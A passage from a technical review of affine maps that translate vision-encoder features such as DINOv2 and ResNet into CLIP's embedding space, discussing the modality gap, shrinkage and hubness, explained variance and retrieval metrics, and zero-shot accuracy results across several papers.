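The mapped scores rank image 2 first and image 4 last. With the offset, image 1 ranks first and image 3 last. Cosine similarity also reorders images 3 and 4, because it divides each image's score by a different length. Searching a collection for the best match to a phrase is therefore more fragile than choosing a label for one picture.

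Scaling the shifted text vectors back to length 1 can also change the ranking of classes. Suppose a second label is u = (0.8, 0.6). Image 1 scores 2.6 for u and 2.3 for t, and the offset raises both by 5, so u still leads. But u + g is longer than t + g, and dividing by these lengths gives t the higher score, 2.68 to 2.65. In general |t_c + g|² = 1 + 2g·t_c + |g|², so the lengths stay equal only if g·t_c is the same for every label. This is why Chowers and colleagues, who compare distances, need a gap perpendicular to the differences among the texts.

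If the image-side offset b is off by a vector e, the score of label c rises by e·t_c on every image. Some labels gain more than others, so the ranking of classes changes even without rescaling. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* measures this effect in CLIP by moving image and text embeddings towards each other. The shift favours labels with a large value of −g·t_c, where g is the gap vector. When the correction was too strong, these labels received more of the predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 over ten datasets. At the setting with the lowest accuracy, five classes received an average of 67% of the images whose predicted label had changed from right to wrong. A map fitted on one kind of image and used on another could have the same problem, because b depends on the averages of the images used in the fit.

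*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that the real gap is close to a constant offset, with nearly the same vector for every image–text pair. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, found more variation, especially between single pairs. On captioned photographs, the gap of a single pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with the mean gap, compared with 0.94 for the average gap of a class. The class-level figure matters more here because a label has to fit a whole class of images.

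If CLIP's image vectors did not vary along g, Wᵀg would be zero, and the offset would add the same constant to every image's score, leaving even the ranking of images unchanged. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap is perpendicular to the image vectors, based on a cosine of 0.00 ± 0.06 between the gap and an image's deviation from the average image. The average of 0.00 is weak evidence, since deviations from an average cancel out along any direction. The spread of 0.06 is more informative. A random direction in 512 dimensions would give a spread of about 0.04, so images seem to vary along the gap at least as much as along a typical direction.

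### Shrinkage towards the average image

Least squares also makes the mapped features less spread out than the CLIP embeddings they approximate. Its residuals are uncorrelated with its predictions, so along any direction in CLIP space, the target variance is the sum of the prediction and residual variances. If the source features explain a fraction R² of the variance along a direction, the standard deviation of the mapped features there is √R² times that of the CLIP embeddings. It falls to 85% of the CLIP value at an R² of 0.72 and to 50% at 0.25. A ridge penalty shrinks it further.

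For a single image, h(z) = ȳ + W(z − z̄). If the source features that help predict CLIP's vectors are close to their averages, the image lands close to ȳ, however unusual its own CLIP vector may be. The comparison between two classes then has two parts:

(t_a − t_c)·ȳ + (t_a − t_c)·W(z − z̄).

The first part is how much better the average image matches one label than the other. Shrinkage reduces only the second part, which is specific to this image. Suppose that in CLIP the average image matches "dog" better than "wolf" by 0.02, while the image-specific part shifts the difference by 0.03 towards "wolf". CLIP labels the image "wolf". If the image-specific part shrinks to 60%, it falls to 0.018 and the stitched classifier labels the image "dog". If the source features predict nothing, every image gets the label that best matches the average image.

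A label that attracts a disproportionate share of images is called a hub. Before CLIP, *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) examined hubs in regressions from image features onto word vectors. It proved that the largest spread of the predictions along any direction cannot exceed that of the targets, even without a ridge penalty. It also showed that when the predictions centre on the origin, the word vectors nearest the origin tend to become hubs. CLIP's text vectors all have length 1, so none is nearer the origin than another, and the likely hubs are instead the labels with the highest ȳ·t_c.

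Shrinkage also affects the cosine scores. As h(z) approaches the average image embedding ȳ, its cosine with a text approaches ȳ's cosine with that text. Badly predicted pictures of a dog and a bus therefore both get middling scores for "dog", when the first should be high and the second low. A threshold that works for CLIP's own similarities, such as counting a concept as present above 0.25, will not work for the mapped features.

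### Centring images and texts

Let t̄ be the average text vector. Centring each modality on its own average gives

score of label c = cos(W(z − z̄), t_c − t̄).

This removes the constant offset between the modalities and the average image's higher similarity to some labels than to others. It also cancels shrinkage that is equal in all directions, because cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. Uneven shrinkage remains, so distinctions that the source encoder captures poorly still have too little effect on the similarity.

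Centring also has drawbacks. A generic label such as "object" may lie close to t̄, and scaling its short centred vector up to length 1 magnifies its incidental differences from the average. Since t̄ depends on the list of labels, adding one class can change the scores of all the others. In a search across images, centring also gives an image that barely differs from the average the same weight as one with a strong signal.

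The effect of centring on CLIP's accuracy varies. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* reports changes from −4.2 percentage points on a set of flower photographs to +4.1 on satellite images. With a generic prompt, the gain on the satellite images reached 15.3 points. On a different task, Zhang and colleagues found that centring made classifiers trained on image vectors work better on text vectors.

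Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* that image and text embeddings remain clearly separate even when shifted to have the same mean. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few learned directions, and deleted the directions active for only one modality. This nearly closed the gap and preserved retrieval and zero-shot performance. An affine map fitted to CLIP's image vectors is also fitted to the image-only directions, although they contribute little to a comparison with text.

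### Mapping the text instead of the images

A label with CLIP text vector t can be represented in the source encoder's space in two ways. The vector Wᵀt gives weights for scoring source features. A reverse map, fitted to predict source features from CLIP image vectors, gives Rt + r, an estimate of the features the source encoder would produce for an image with CLIP vector t. No image has that vector, because t lies on the text side of the modality gap.

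For the four images, the least-squares reverse map has R with rows (6/11, −3/11) and (0, 1), and r = (−3/11, −1). It sends t = (0.6, 0.8) to about (−0.16, −0.20). Both coordinates of t are below those of the average image vector, (1, 1), so the map returns below-average features. Scoring the images against these features ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, the reverse of the stitched classifier's order. Centring can fix this. If the labels average (0, 0), the centred label maps to Rt, about (0.11, 0.80), which restores the order 2, 1, 3, 4.

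In theory, the gap between image and text vectors doesn't have to cause this problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear function fitted to images with a regularised squared loss does equally well on the matching texts if the gap is constant and perpendicular to the image vectors, and those vectors have zero mean in the directions perpendicular to the gap. Real gaps meet these conditions only roughly.

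Shipard and colleagues found that mapping the text lowered average accuracy over nine datasets for all five of their encoders. The loss ranged from 1.8 percentage points for DINO to 13.4 for the small MobileNetV3, whose accuracy on pet breeds fell from 64.2% to 14.9%. Accuracy rose in some individual cases, such as from 29.3% to 32.4% for DINOv2 on bird species. They suggest that the modality gap caused the loss, and the four-image example shows how it could do so. Repeating the comparison with centred text would test this explanation.

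Shipard and colleagues suggest that mapping the text could suit devices with little computing power, since images then need no extra matrix multiplication. But the forward map can avoid that multiplication too, because Wᵀt and b·t can be computed in advance.

Earlier work on zero-shot learning favoured the opposite direction, mapping labels into the image space. Shigeto and colleagues used this approach to raise accuracy from 22.6% to 41.3% on photographs of ten animal species absent from training, and the hubs almost disappeared. *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) argues the same for neural networks. The difference probably lies in the training data. Shigeto and colleagues fitted their reverse map on word vectors paired with images, so a new label resembled the inputs used in the fit. A reverse map from CLIP is fitted mainly or entirely on image vectors, and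 a text vector lies outside the region those vectors occupy.

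## Measuring the translation by explained variance and retrieval

The most direct test of a fitted map compares its outputs with CLIP's own vectors on images not used to fit it. Some metrics measure how far each mapped vector is from CLIP's vector for the same image. Others measure whether the right image can be retrieved from a collection using the mapped vector. A map can do well on one kind of metric and badly on the other.

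### Explained variance

Explained variance, R², compares the map's error with the error of a constant guess. For coordinate k of CLIP space,

R²ₖ = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢₖ − hₖ(zᵢ))² / Σᵢ (yᵢₖ − ȳₖ)².

The denominator is the squared error from predicting the average ȳₖ for every image. A perfect map scores 1, and predicting the average scores 0. A map can score below 0 on new images if it does worse than predicting the average.

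In the four-image example, CLIP's first coordinate takes the values 3, 1, 0 and 0. Their squared deviations from the average of 1 sum to 6. The map misses each value by 0.5, for a total squared error of 1, so R² is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6. The second coordinate fits exactly, so its R² is 1.

Two ways of combining the coordinates are common. One is the plain average, which for 5/6 and 1 is 0.92. The other is pooling, which adds up the errors and the deviations over all coordinates before dividing, and gives 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Rotating the axes of CLIP space leaves the pooled figure unchanged but can change the plain average (a 45° turn lowers it to 0.87). Papers rarely specify which they report, and small differences between their results may come from this alone.

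Moayeri and colleagues measured R² on ImageNet's test images for maps between six groups of encoders: supervised ResNets, ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes to the image, supervised vision transformers, self-supervised ResNets, self-supervised vision transformers, and CLIP models. R² was often above 0.6, and higher between encoders with the same architecture or training procedure. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues later found values in line with this, all between 0.72 and 0.84.

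The 2023 paper does not compare source layers. It varies the encoders, the number of images and classes, and the training objective, but it always maps the encoder's final features. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues justify using the penultimate layer by mistakenly citing the 2023 paper as having found that this layer gave the highest R². The penultimate layer is still a sensible default, but neither paper tests it against the alternatives.

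### What an average over directions can hide

R² is also defined along any single direction a in CLIP space, as one minus the variance of a·(y − h) divided by the variance of a·y. For the labels t = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0.8, 0.6) in the four-image example, the map explains 92% of the variance along t and 88% along u, but only 83% along t − u, the direction that determines which label scores higher. R² is lowest along (2, −1), at 82%, which is below its value along either coordinate.

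The losses are mild here because the space has only two dimensions. In a 512-dimensional space, a map can lose a direction completely with little effect on the average. Suppose the direction separating two dog breeds carries 0.1% of the variance of CLIP's image vectors. A map that predicts nothing along it loses 0.001 of pooled R². A map with a pooled R² of 0.72 leaves 28% of the variance unexplained, as much as 280 such directions carry. Anyone who cares about a particular distinction should therefore compute R² along the difference between the text vectors of the two classes.

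R² also depends on the images. If the squared error stays at 0.25 while the variance of the targets falls from 2 to 0.5, as it might on a set containing only dogs, R² falls from 0.875 to 0.5. On a set with many classes, much of the variance lies between the classes. A predictor that was given only an image's class, and returned that class's average CLIP vector, would have an R² equal to the between-class share of the variance. If that share is 60%, a map with an R² of 0.6 may carry no information about an image beyond its class. The between-class share is easy to compute and is a much more informative baseline than zero.

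Abbasishahkoo and colleagues provide an indirect check on how well R² predicts usefulness. They used the mapped features to find the concepts in many subsets of test images, scored each subset by how varied its concepts were, and correlated the scores with Geometric Diversity, an established diversity measure. The rank correlations were between 0.90 and 0.98 with CLIP as the target and between 0.76 and 0.94 with SigLIP, a difference they attribute to the lower R² of the SigLIP maps. The results fit that explanation within each dataset but not across datasets. The SigLIP map for ImageNet had the lowest R², 0.72, but its correlations were all at least 0.90, while the map for CIFAR-100 had an R² of 0.80 and the lowest correlation, 0.76. R² seems better suited to comparing maps on the same images than on different ones.

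### Mean cosine similarity

CLIP compares vectors by angle, but the average of cos(h(zᵢ), yᵢ) over the test images can be misleading. CLIP's image vectors all lean in a common direction, so even a map that ignores the image gets a high score. In the four-image example, the constant prediction (1, 1) has an average cosine of 0.85 with CLIP's vectors for the first three images; the fourth is the zero vector, which has no direction. The fitted map reaches 0.96, which looks like a modest improvement even though the constant prediction contains no information about the image.

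The inflation is easy to calculate when CLIP's vectors have length 1. The constant prediction ȳ has an average cosine of |ȳ| with them, and |ȳ|² is the average cosine between the vectors of two images drawn at random. If random pairs average 0.5, the constant prediction has an average cosine of √0.5, or about 0.71.

The same algebra relates the cosine to R². For a least-squares map, on the images used to fit it, the average of h·y equals the average of |h|², which is |ȳ|² + R²(1 − |ȳ|²), with R² pooled. If the predictions all have about the same length, the mean cosine is roughly the square root of this average. With |ȳ|² = 0.5, the mean cosine ranges only from about 0.71 for a useless map to 1 for a perfect one. An R² of 0.5 gives about 0.87, and an R² of 0.72 gives about 0.93. Balasubramanian and colleagues found a cosine distance of 0.23 for DeiT, a similarity of 0.77, which is hard to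 interpret without the score of the constant prediction. Subtracting ȳ from both vectors before taking the cosine removes this problem.

Small differences in mean cosine can accompany large differences in retrieval performance. For example, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) used a trained network (not an affine map) to translate the output of Granite, an encoder trained only on text, into CLIP space, then searched 5,000 photographs by caption. The average cosine between a caption and its photograph was 0.23, against 0.30 for CLIP's own text encoder. The right photograph ranked in the top 16 for 23% of the captions, against 75% with CLIP, and its average rank was 234, against 23. Retrieval depends on how much more similar a caption is to the right image than to the wrong ones, which the average similarity to the right image does not measure.

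### Retained accuracy

Retained accuracy measures how well the target model's classifier works on mapped features compared with the target's own features. Moayeri and colleagues pass each test image through the source encoder and the affine map, apply the target's classification head, and divide the resulting accuracy by the head's accuracy on the target's own features. CLIP has no trained head, so its text vectors for the ImageNet classes presumably serve as one. Retained accuracy for maps into CLIP would then be the same as relative zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

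Unlike R², this measure gives weight only to directions that the head uses. This is useful, but it also means the measure misses some errors. With ten classes, the differences among the ten weight vectors span at most nine directions, so in a 512-dimensional space, errors in the remaining directions (at least 503) don't affect the score. Errors that don't move an image across a class boundary don't affect it either.

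The 2023 comparison found that maps into CLIP retain accuracy well, and better than maps out of it. It also found that supervised vision transformers did especially well as sources. They apparently reached higher accuracy with other models' heads than those models did themselves. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to richer features.

A retained accuracy above 100% helps classification, but it also shows that the map is not an exact translation, since a perfect copy of the target's features would retain exactly 100%. The mapped features must differ from the target's in a way that helps on this task. For an encoder trained on ImageNet labels and tested on ImageNet, the likely reason is that its features already separate those classes sharply. Retained accuracy can therefore be high while R² is low, because features that sit tightly around their class averages are easy to classify but don't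 capture the differences between CLIP's vectors within a class.

### Finding the same image

Retrieval can detect this loss. The test needs a gallery, a collection of N images for which CLIP has computed vectors. Each mapped vector h(zᵢ) serves as a query, and a program ranks the gallery by similarity to it. Let rᵢ be the rank of CLIP's vector for the same image. Two summaries are common:

- **Recall at k** is the share of queries with rᵢ ≤ k.
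- **Mean reciprocal rank** (MRR) is the average of 1/rᵢ.

If three queries have ranks 1, 2 and 10, recall at 1 is 1/3, recall at 5 is 2/3, and MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. MRR mostly reflects the top of the list, since falling from first place to second lowers a query's reciprocal rank by 0.5, about as much as falling from second to last in a very long list.

Errors that don't change the ranking don't affect retrieval scores. In the four-image example, every mapped vector lies 0.5 from its own CLIP vector and more than 1.1 from the others, so recall at 1 and MRR are both perfect although R² is not. A fifth gallery image with the CLIP vector (2.4, 1) would lie 0.1 from the first query, (2.5, 1), and rank first for that query. MRR over the original four queries would then drop from 1 to 0.875, even though the map is unchanged.

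### Gallery size and near-duplicates

Recall can depend heavily on gallery size. Suppose a randomly chosen wrong image scores higher than the right one with probability 0.001. In a gallery of N images, the right image then comes first with probability 0.999ᴺ⁻¹, which is 91% for 100 images, 37% for 1,000, and practically zero for 10,000. Actual recall falls more gradually because real queries vary in difficulty, but a recall figure is still nearly meaningless without its gallery size. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025), which predicts DINOv2 vectors from brain recordings and then searches for the image, partly attributes its better result on one dataset to a gallery of 50 images instead of 100. Dividing the average rank by N makes it easier to compare across galleries. The result is about 4.7% for the Granite captions and about 0.5% for CLIP's own.

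In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured how the overlap between two encoders' nearest neighbours changes as galleries grow to millions of images, without fitting a map. For each query, they listed the k nearest neighbours according to each encoder and recorded the share that appeared on both lists. Between DINOv2 and a language model that processed the captions, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of encoders for the same kind of data, including DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large galleries.

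That is encouraging for linear stitching, whose regression targets are CLIP's image vectors. It suggests that DINOv2 and CLIP agree considerably about fine differences between pictures, though shared neighbours do not guarantee that an affine map can convert one space into the other. Koepke and colleagues also found that the overlap between images and text stayed stable as the gallery grew if k was kept at 1% of its size. Image and text encoders agree on broad categories, and a small gallery mostly tests those.

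Larger galleries are harder because they are denser. In DINOv2's space, the average cosine between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 with 1,024 images to 0.91 with a million. The extreme case is a near-duplicate, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently. When only the original image counts as right, near-duplicates lower recall, because it is very hard to rank the original above them. When the measure is shared neighbours, they raise the score, because any two encoders will place the copies together. Koepke and colleagues removed near-duplicates for this reason, but most of the image–text matches that remained in their largest galleries were copies that the filter had missed.

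### Same image or same class

Retrieval by class is more lenient because a result counts as correct if it belongs to the query's class. The usual summary is precision at k, the share of the first k results that are correct. Near-duplicates raise this score if they have the same label. A map that preserves only class information could score perfectly while ranking the original image no higher than chance within its class.

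Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, show how much the two measures can differ. They compared ResNet-50, two vision transformers and DINOv2 with one another, and used neither CLIP nor an affine map. They described each image by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor images (1,000 for ImageNet and 500 for the other datasets), so that two encoders that arrange images similarly produce similar lists of numbers. The simplest version uses cosine similarity to the anchors. The others measure distance through a small network trained on top of each encoder, either to predict classes or to tell individual images apart.

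The table gives the MRR for finding the same image across two encoders, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on one encoder's lists and applied to another's. Both are averages over pairs of encoders.

| How similarity to the anchors is measured | CIFAR-10 MRR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet MRR | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between features | 0.129 | 0.907 | 0.221 | 0.549 |
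| Distance between class scores | 0.047 | 0.955 | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Distance between class probabilities | 0.012 | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.623 |
| Distance in a network that tells images apart | 0.387 | 0.915 | 0.566 | 0.479 |

On both datasets, the version with the highest accuracy has the lowest MRR. On CIFAR-10, class probabilities give an accuracy of 96% but an MRR of only 0.012. If the gallery is the standard test set of 10,000 images, with 1,000 per class, a method that always identified the class and guessed within it would have an MRR of about 0.0075. Class probabilities therefore transfer barely more than the class from one encoder to the other.

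The MRR figures somewhat overstate how well an ordinary search would perform. Yu and colleagues average the similarity of image i in the first encoder to image j in the second with the similarity of j in the first to i in the second. An ordinary search cannot do that, because it would need both encoders to process both the queries and the gallery. Without the averaging, the best ImageNet figure falls from 0.566 to 0.358. The paper compares its method with a fitted linear map only between small autoencoders trained on simple images, where the linear map did worse. These results do not show how well an affine map would find the same image across DINOv2 and CLIP.

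### Finding images from text

The third kind of retrieval uses a text vector to search a gallery of mapped features. This is closest to what people want from the method, although offsets and vector lengths can change the order of the results.

The best quantitative evidence comes from Moayeri and colleagues, who mapped a supervised ResNet-50 into CLIP space and ranked the images of RIVAL10, a ten-class dataset, by their similarity to each of 28 attributes. They scored each ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a random image with the attribute ranks above a random image without it. The average was 0.8, compared with 0.5 for chance, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. Attributes that name a part of an object scored highest, some almost perfectly, and colours scored lowest.

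AUROC does not depend on gallery size, but this also means it can make a search look better than it is. Suppose that 1% of images have an attribute, and that the similarities of images with and without it follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.8 means the two distributions are centered about 1.2 standard deviations apart. A threshold that retrieves 1% of the images without the attribute will then retrieve about 13% of those with it, and only about one in nine of the retrieved images will have the attribute.

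A search can combine several conditions and return only the images that pass all of them. Moayeri and colleagues noticed that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation and weights the words of a long query unevenly, so they split the query into separate concepts. An image passes a condition if its similarity to the concept is at least a chosen number of standard deviations above the average over the collection, or below it for a concept that should be absent. Setting thresholds relative to the collection makes sense for mapped features, because their raw similarities span a narrower range than CLIP's.

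One search, with a DINO ResNet-50, required similarity to "a dog" to be at least 2.25 standard deviations above average, and similarity to "the beach" and "the sunset" to be at least 2 above. Another was for skis (4 above) without snow (2 below) or people (1 below). A third used a supervised ResNet-50 to find orange cats that were not indoors. The retrieved pictures look right, but Moayeri and colleagues judged them only by eye. They report neither precision nor the number of suitable images that the search missed. That number could well be large, because only about six images in a million would pass the dog search if its three similarities were independent and normally distributed. The thresholds also differ from query to query, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them in advance.

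### The missing test on captioned photographs

The standard benchmarks for searching images by text are COCO and Flickr30k, collections of photographs with five human-written captions each. *Distill CLIP (DCLIP)* (2025) describes the usual test sets, which have 5,000 images for COCO and 1,000 for Flickr30k. No one appears to have published recall figures on either benchmark for a DINO-type encoder or a masked autoencoder mapped into CLIP space by an affine map. Shipard and colleagues mapped both DINO and DINOv2, but scored their maps by zero-shot classification.

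CLIP's own recall would be the natural baseline for such a test. *Linear Alignment of Vision-language Models for Image Captioning* (2023) reports it for several of CLIP's image encoders. With the smallest ResNet, the correct photograph ranks first for 28.4% of COCO captions and 57.9% of Flickr30k captions. The larger COCO gallery probably accounts for part of the difference. Image-to-caption recall is higher, at 50.2% and 80.8%, partly because each image has five correct captions while each caption has only one correct image. These scores understate how often the retrieved result fits, since a caption such as "a man riding a wave" describes many photographs but the benchmark accepts only one.

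Several papers come near the missing experiment, but each changes something essential:

- *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) keeps DINOv2 frozen and measures recall at 1 on both datasets. It trains a new text encoder for the purpose, and adds trainable layers on top of DINOv2.
- Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, fit a linear map by least squares and test it by retrieval on COCO. Their map leads to the space of a sentence encoder instead of CLIP, so the fit needs captioned images.
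- *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (2026) pairs DINOv2 with a sentence encoder on 1,000 Flickr30k images. For most of its methods it averages the five captions of each image into one vector, which gives a fuller description than any single caption a user might type.
- Yu and colleagues combine CLIP's text encoder with other image encoders on Flickr30k, again through anchors. The average MRR rises from 0.30 with cosine similarity to 0.41 with the network that tells images apart, but this average appears to include pairs of two image encoders and pairs of two text encoders, which are much easier to match.

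## Zero-shot accuracy after mapping

Most papers that map an encoder into CLIP space evaluate the result by zero-shot accuracy, the share of test images whose mapped features lie closest to the text vector of the right class. This score is easy to compare with CLIP's own, and it tests what people usually want to use the mapping for. But it depends on what the source encoder captures about the image, how well the map reproduces CLIP's vectors, how good CLIP's text vectors are, and how the prompts are worded, so one cannot tell from a low score alone which of these is at fault.

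### The protocol

The test follows CLIP's zero-shot procedure, without further training, but replaces CLIP's image vectors with the mapped features. The baseline is the accuracy of CLIP's image encoder with the same text vectors. Relative zero-shot accuracy is the accuracy of the mapped features divided by this baseline.

Moayeri and colleagues intended CLIP's score as an upper bound, since CLIP's image encoder is much larger than their source encoders. They chose a prompt to suit each test set, such as "a pixelated photo of a {}" for the tiny images of CIFAR-10 and "a swatch of the color {}" for colours. They did not tune the wording, and they used the same prompts for every encoder.

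### The 2023 results by task

The easiest tasks used ImageNet's own images with broader labels. One has 17 groups of animals, such as salamanders, turtles and lizards, each combining several ImageNet classes. Self-supervised vision transformers reached 85% on it after mapping, compared with 6% for guessing. These encoders were trained without labels, so the groups must already have been close to linearly separable in their features. The task is still an easy one, because confusing two kinds of turtle doesn't count as an error and the test images come from the same collection used to train the encoders and the map.

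Moayeri and colleagues then tested the encoders on datasets other than ImageNet, including CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another ten-class set of small images), black-and-white pictures of clothing, and portraits labelled by hair colour. The encoders remained strong classifiers, and a few beat CLIP. The paper shows most of these scores in bar charts without numbers, so it supports general statements better than exact comparisons between encoders.

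Most encoders classified digits only slightly better than chance (10%), both in handwriting and in photographs of house numbers. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes was about twice as accurate as the others on handwritten digits, but still far less accurate than CLIP, which also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders do not represent what distinguishes one digit from another, because digits are of little use for understanding ImageNet.

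That may be right, but the experiment cannot establish it. The digit shown rarely varies between ImageNet photographs, so the regression had little data from which to learn how CLIP represents digits, even if the source features do distinguish them. CLIP's text vectors are also weak at classifying digits. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP ViT-B/16 classifies 31% of house-number images correctly with text vectors and 45% with a linear probe. A linear probe on each source encoder would show whether its features distinguish digits, but the 2023 paper does not include one.

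Accuracy was much higher on textures and simple shapes, and far above chance for most encoders. The texture test uses photographs of surfaces, with class names such as "banded" and "blotchy". The shape test has five classes: circle, octagon, square, star and triangle.

The most surprising result is that most of the encoders beat CLIP at naming colours. Moayeri and colleagues infer that CLIP's image encoder may be less sensitive to colour than to other simple properties. But their test set contains only eleven images, one plain patch per colour, so each image changes the accuracy by about nine percentage points. If the patches were a random sample, a score of nine out of eleven would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 52% and 95%. The patches are also quite unlike the photographs used to fit the map. On real photographs, the same method produced its worst rankings for colours.

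*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) provides some independent support for the idea behind the claim. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same images until both had similar accuracy on ImageNet. The DINO features responded more to colour and style, while the CLIP features captured more about object categories and written text. These findings fit the results on both colours and digits, but they don't show that a mapped encoder names colours better than CLIP. Showing that would take a test with many photographs per colour.

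### Five encoders compared in 2024

Shipard and colleagues reran the 2023 method using its published code, fitted each map on a fifth of ImageNet's training images, and reported the accuracies. The table gives results for three of their five source encoders on six of their nine test sets, with relative zero-shot accuracy in brackets. The DINO and CLIP encoders in the table are ViT-B/16 models, and the DINOv2 encoder is a ViT-B/14.

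| Test set | ResNet-18 | DINO | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday objects and animals) | 55.1 (61%) | 73.0 (81%) | 93.8 (104%) | 90.6 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 31.3 (48%) | 49.0 (75%) | 59.7 (91%) | 65.4 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds) | 62.4 (70%) | 74.6 (83%) | 80.1 (89%) | 89.7 |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 5.4 (10%) | 11.9 (22%) | 18.7 (35%) | 54.3 |
| Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flower) | 2.7 (4%) | 6.4 (9%) | 16.6 (23%) | 71.2 |
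| Stanford Cars (196 car models) | 1.7 (3%) | 1.5 (2%) | 3.3 (5%) | 63.5 |

Accuracy depends heavily on the encoder. On ImageNet, DINOv2 scores nearly twice as high as ResNet-18, and the small MobileNetV3, not in the table, reaches only 18.8%. Accuracy varies even more with the task. The DINOv2 map beats CLIP on CIFAR-10 but is almost useless for identifying car models, where CLIP gets nearly two thirds right.

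The mapped features separate breeds of cat and dog well but lose accuracy on models of car, although both tasks require fine distinctions. This is largely because of what ImageNet contains. More than a hundred of its classes are dog breeds, but its car classes are only broad types, such as "minivan" and "sports car", whereas Stanford Cars labels each car by make, model and year. In a plot of CLIP's image vectors by Shipard and colleagues, ImageNet's photographs are scattered among those of pets and birds, with only a handful among the cars. Fitting the regression on ImageNet therefore did little to preserve the directions that separate one car from another, and fitting it on more suitable images recovers much of the lost accuracy.

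A few of the scores are too close to chance to interpret. On Herbarium-19, which covers 683 plant species, CLIP scores 0.037% and DINO 0.187%, and Shipard and colleagues remark that most of the encoders outperform CLIP. These percentages fit a test set of roughly 2,700 images, of which CLIP would have classified one correctly and DINO five, while guessing would get about four right. On Stanford Cars, the figures fit a test set of about 800 images, so the ResNet-18's lead over DINO is only about two images. The paper's 43.2% average for DINOv2 is also wrong, since the nine printed scores average 46.9%.

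The table doesn't show whether labels or self-supervision produce a better source encoder, because the DINO transformer has about seven times as many parameters as the ResNet-18. Maniparambil and colleagues compared similarly sized encoders trained on ImageNet-1K and found that every encoder trained with labels matched language encoders better than every self-supervised one did. They measured the match by comparing similarities within each space and by pairing images with captions, without CLIP as a target, so their result may not hold for zero-shot accuracy after mapping.

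### A larger DINOv2 in 2025

Gong and colleagues were trying to improve CLIP with the help of DINOv2, and used a linear map from DINOv2 into CLIP space as a baseline. Their source encoder was the large ViT-L/14, with more than three times as many parameters as the image encoder of the CLIP model it was mapped to. They don't specify the loss used to train the map, which need not have been plain squared error. The results for CLIP ViT-B/16 as the target, with the highest relative accuracy first, are:

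| Test set | DINOv2 mapped | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.3 | 65.6 | 115% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 54.7 | 48.3 | 113% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 107% |
| ImageNet | 69.0 | 67.7 | 102% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 80.7 | 89.0 | 91% |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 73.7 | 82.2 | 90% |
| Textures | 34.3 | 45.0 | 76% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.4 | 55.9 | 72% |
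| Facial expressions | 27.2 | 46.4 | 59% |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 33.3 | 58.2 | 57% |

The mapped encoder now beats CLIP on ImageNet, which no encoder did in the 2024 comparison. It also beats CLIP on drawings of ImageNet's classes and on both CIFAR datasets, but does worse on all the others. The gaps are largest on aerial photographs and faces, which again are very different from ImageNet's subject matter.

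Gong and colleagues also tested tissue images with two classes. The mapped DINOv2 scored 50.0% and CLIP scored 50.7%, a relative accuracy of 99%, but neither did meaningfully better than the 50% expected by chance. Relative accuracy therefore means little unless CLIP scores well above chance.

Using a stronger CLIP model improved accuracy surprisingly little. Gong and colleagues mapped features from the same DINOv2 model into the embedding spaces of three CLIP models. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over their other eleven test sets.

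| Target | ImageNet, mapped | ImageNet, CLIP | Other sets, mapped | Other sets, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 69.0 | 67.7 | 54.2 | 61.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 54.1 | 65.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger images | 71.3 | 75.8 | 54.5 | 66.1 |

CLIP's own average rises by almost five points from the first row to the last, while the mapped encoder's rises by less than half a point. The mapped encoder is probably limited by how well a linear function of DINOv2's features can predict CLIP's vectors for subjects outside ImageNet, and evidently not by the quality of the target.

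No one appears to have published zero-shot results for a plain affine map from DINOv3 (Meta's successor to DINOv2) or into the space of SigLIP 2 (a recent competitor of CLIP). Abbasishahkoo and colleagues mapped three encoders into the original SigLIP's space, but they reported explained variance instead of zero-shot accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a text-compatible version of the encoder that compares well with the original CLIP on zero-shot classification and falls slightly behind SigLIP 2. This version uses a new text encoder and extra layers, following the recipe of *DINOv2 Meets Text*. Its accuracy is evidence that DINOv3's features can support text-based classification, but not that an affine map into an existing space would be enough.

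### What the score mixes

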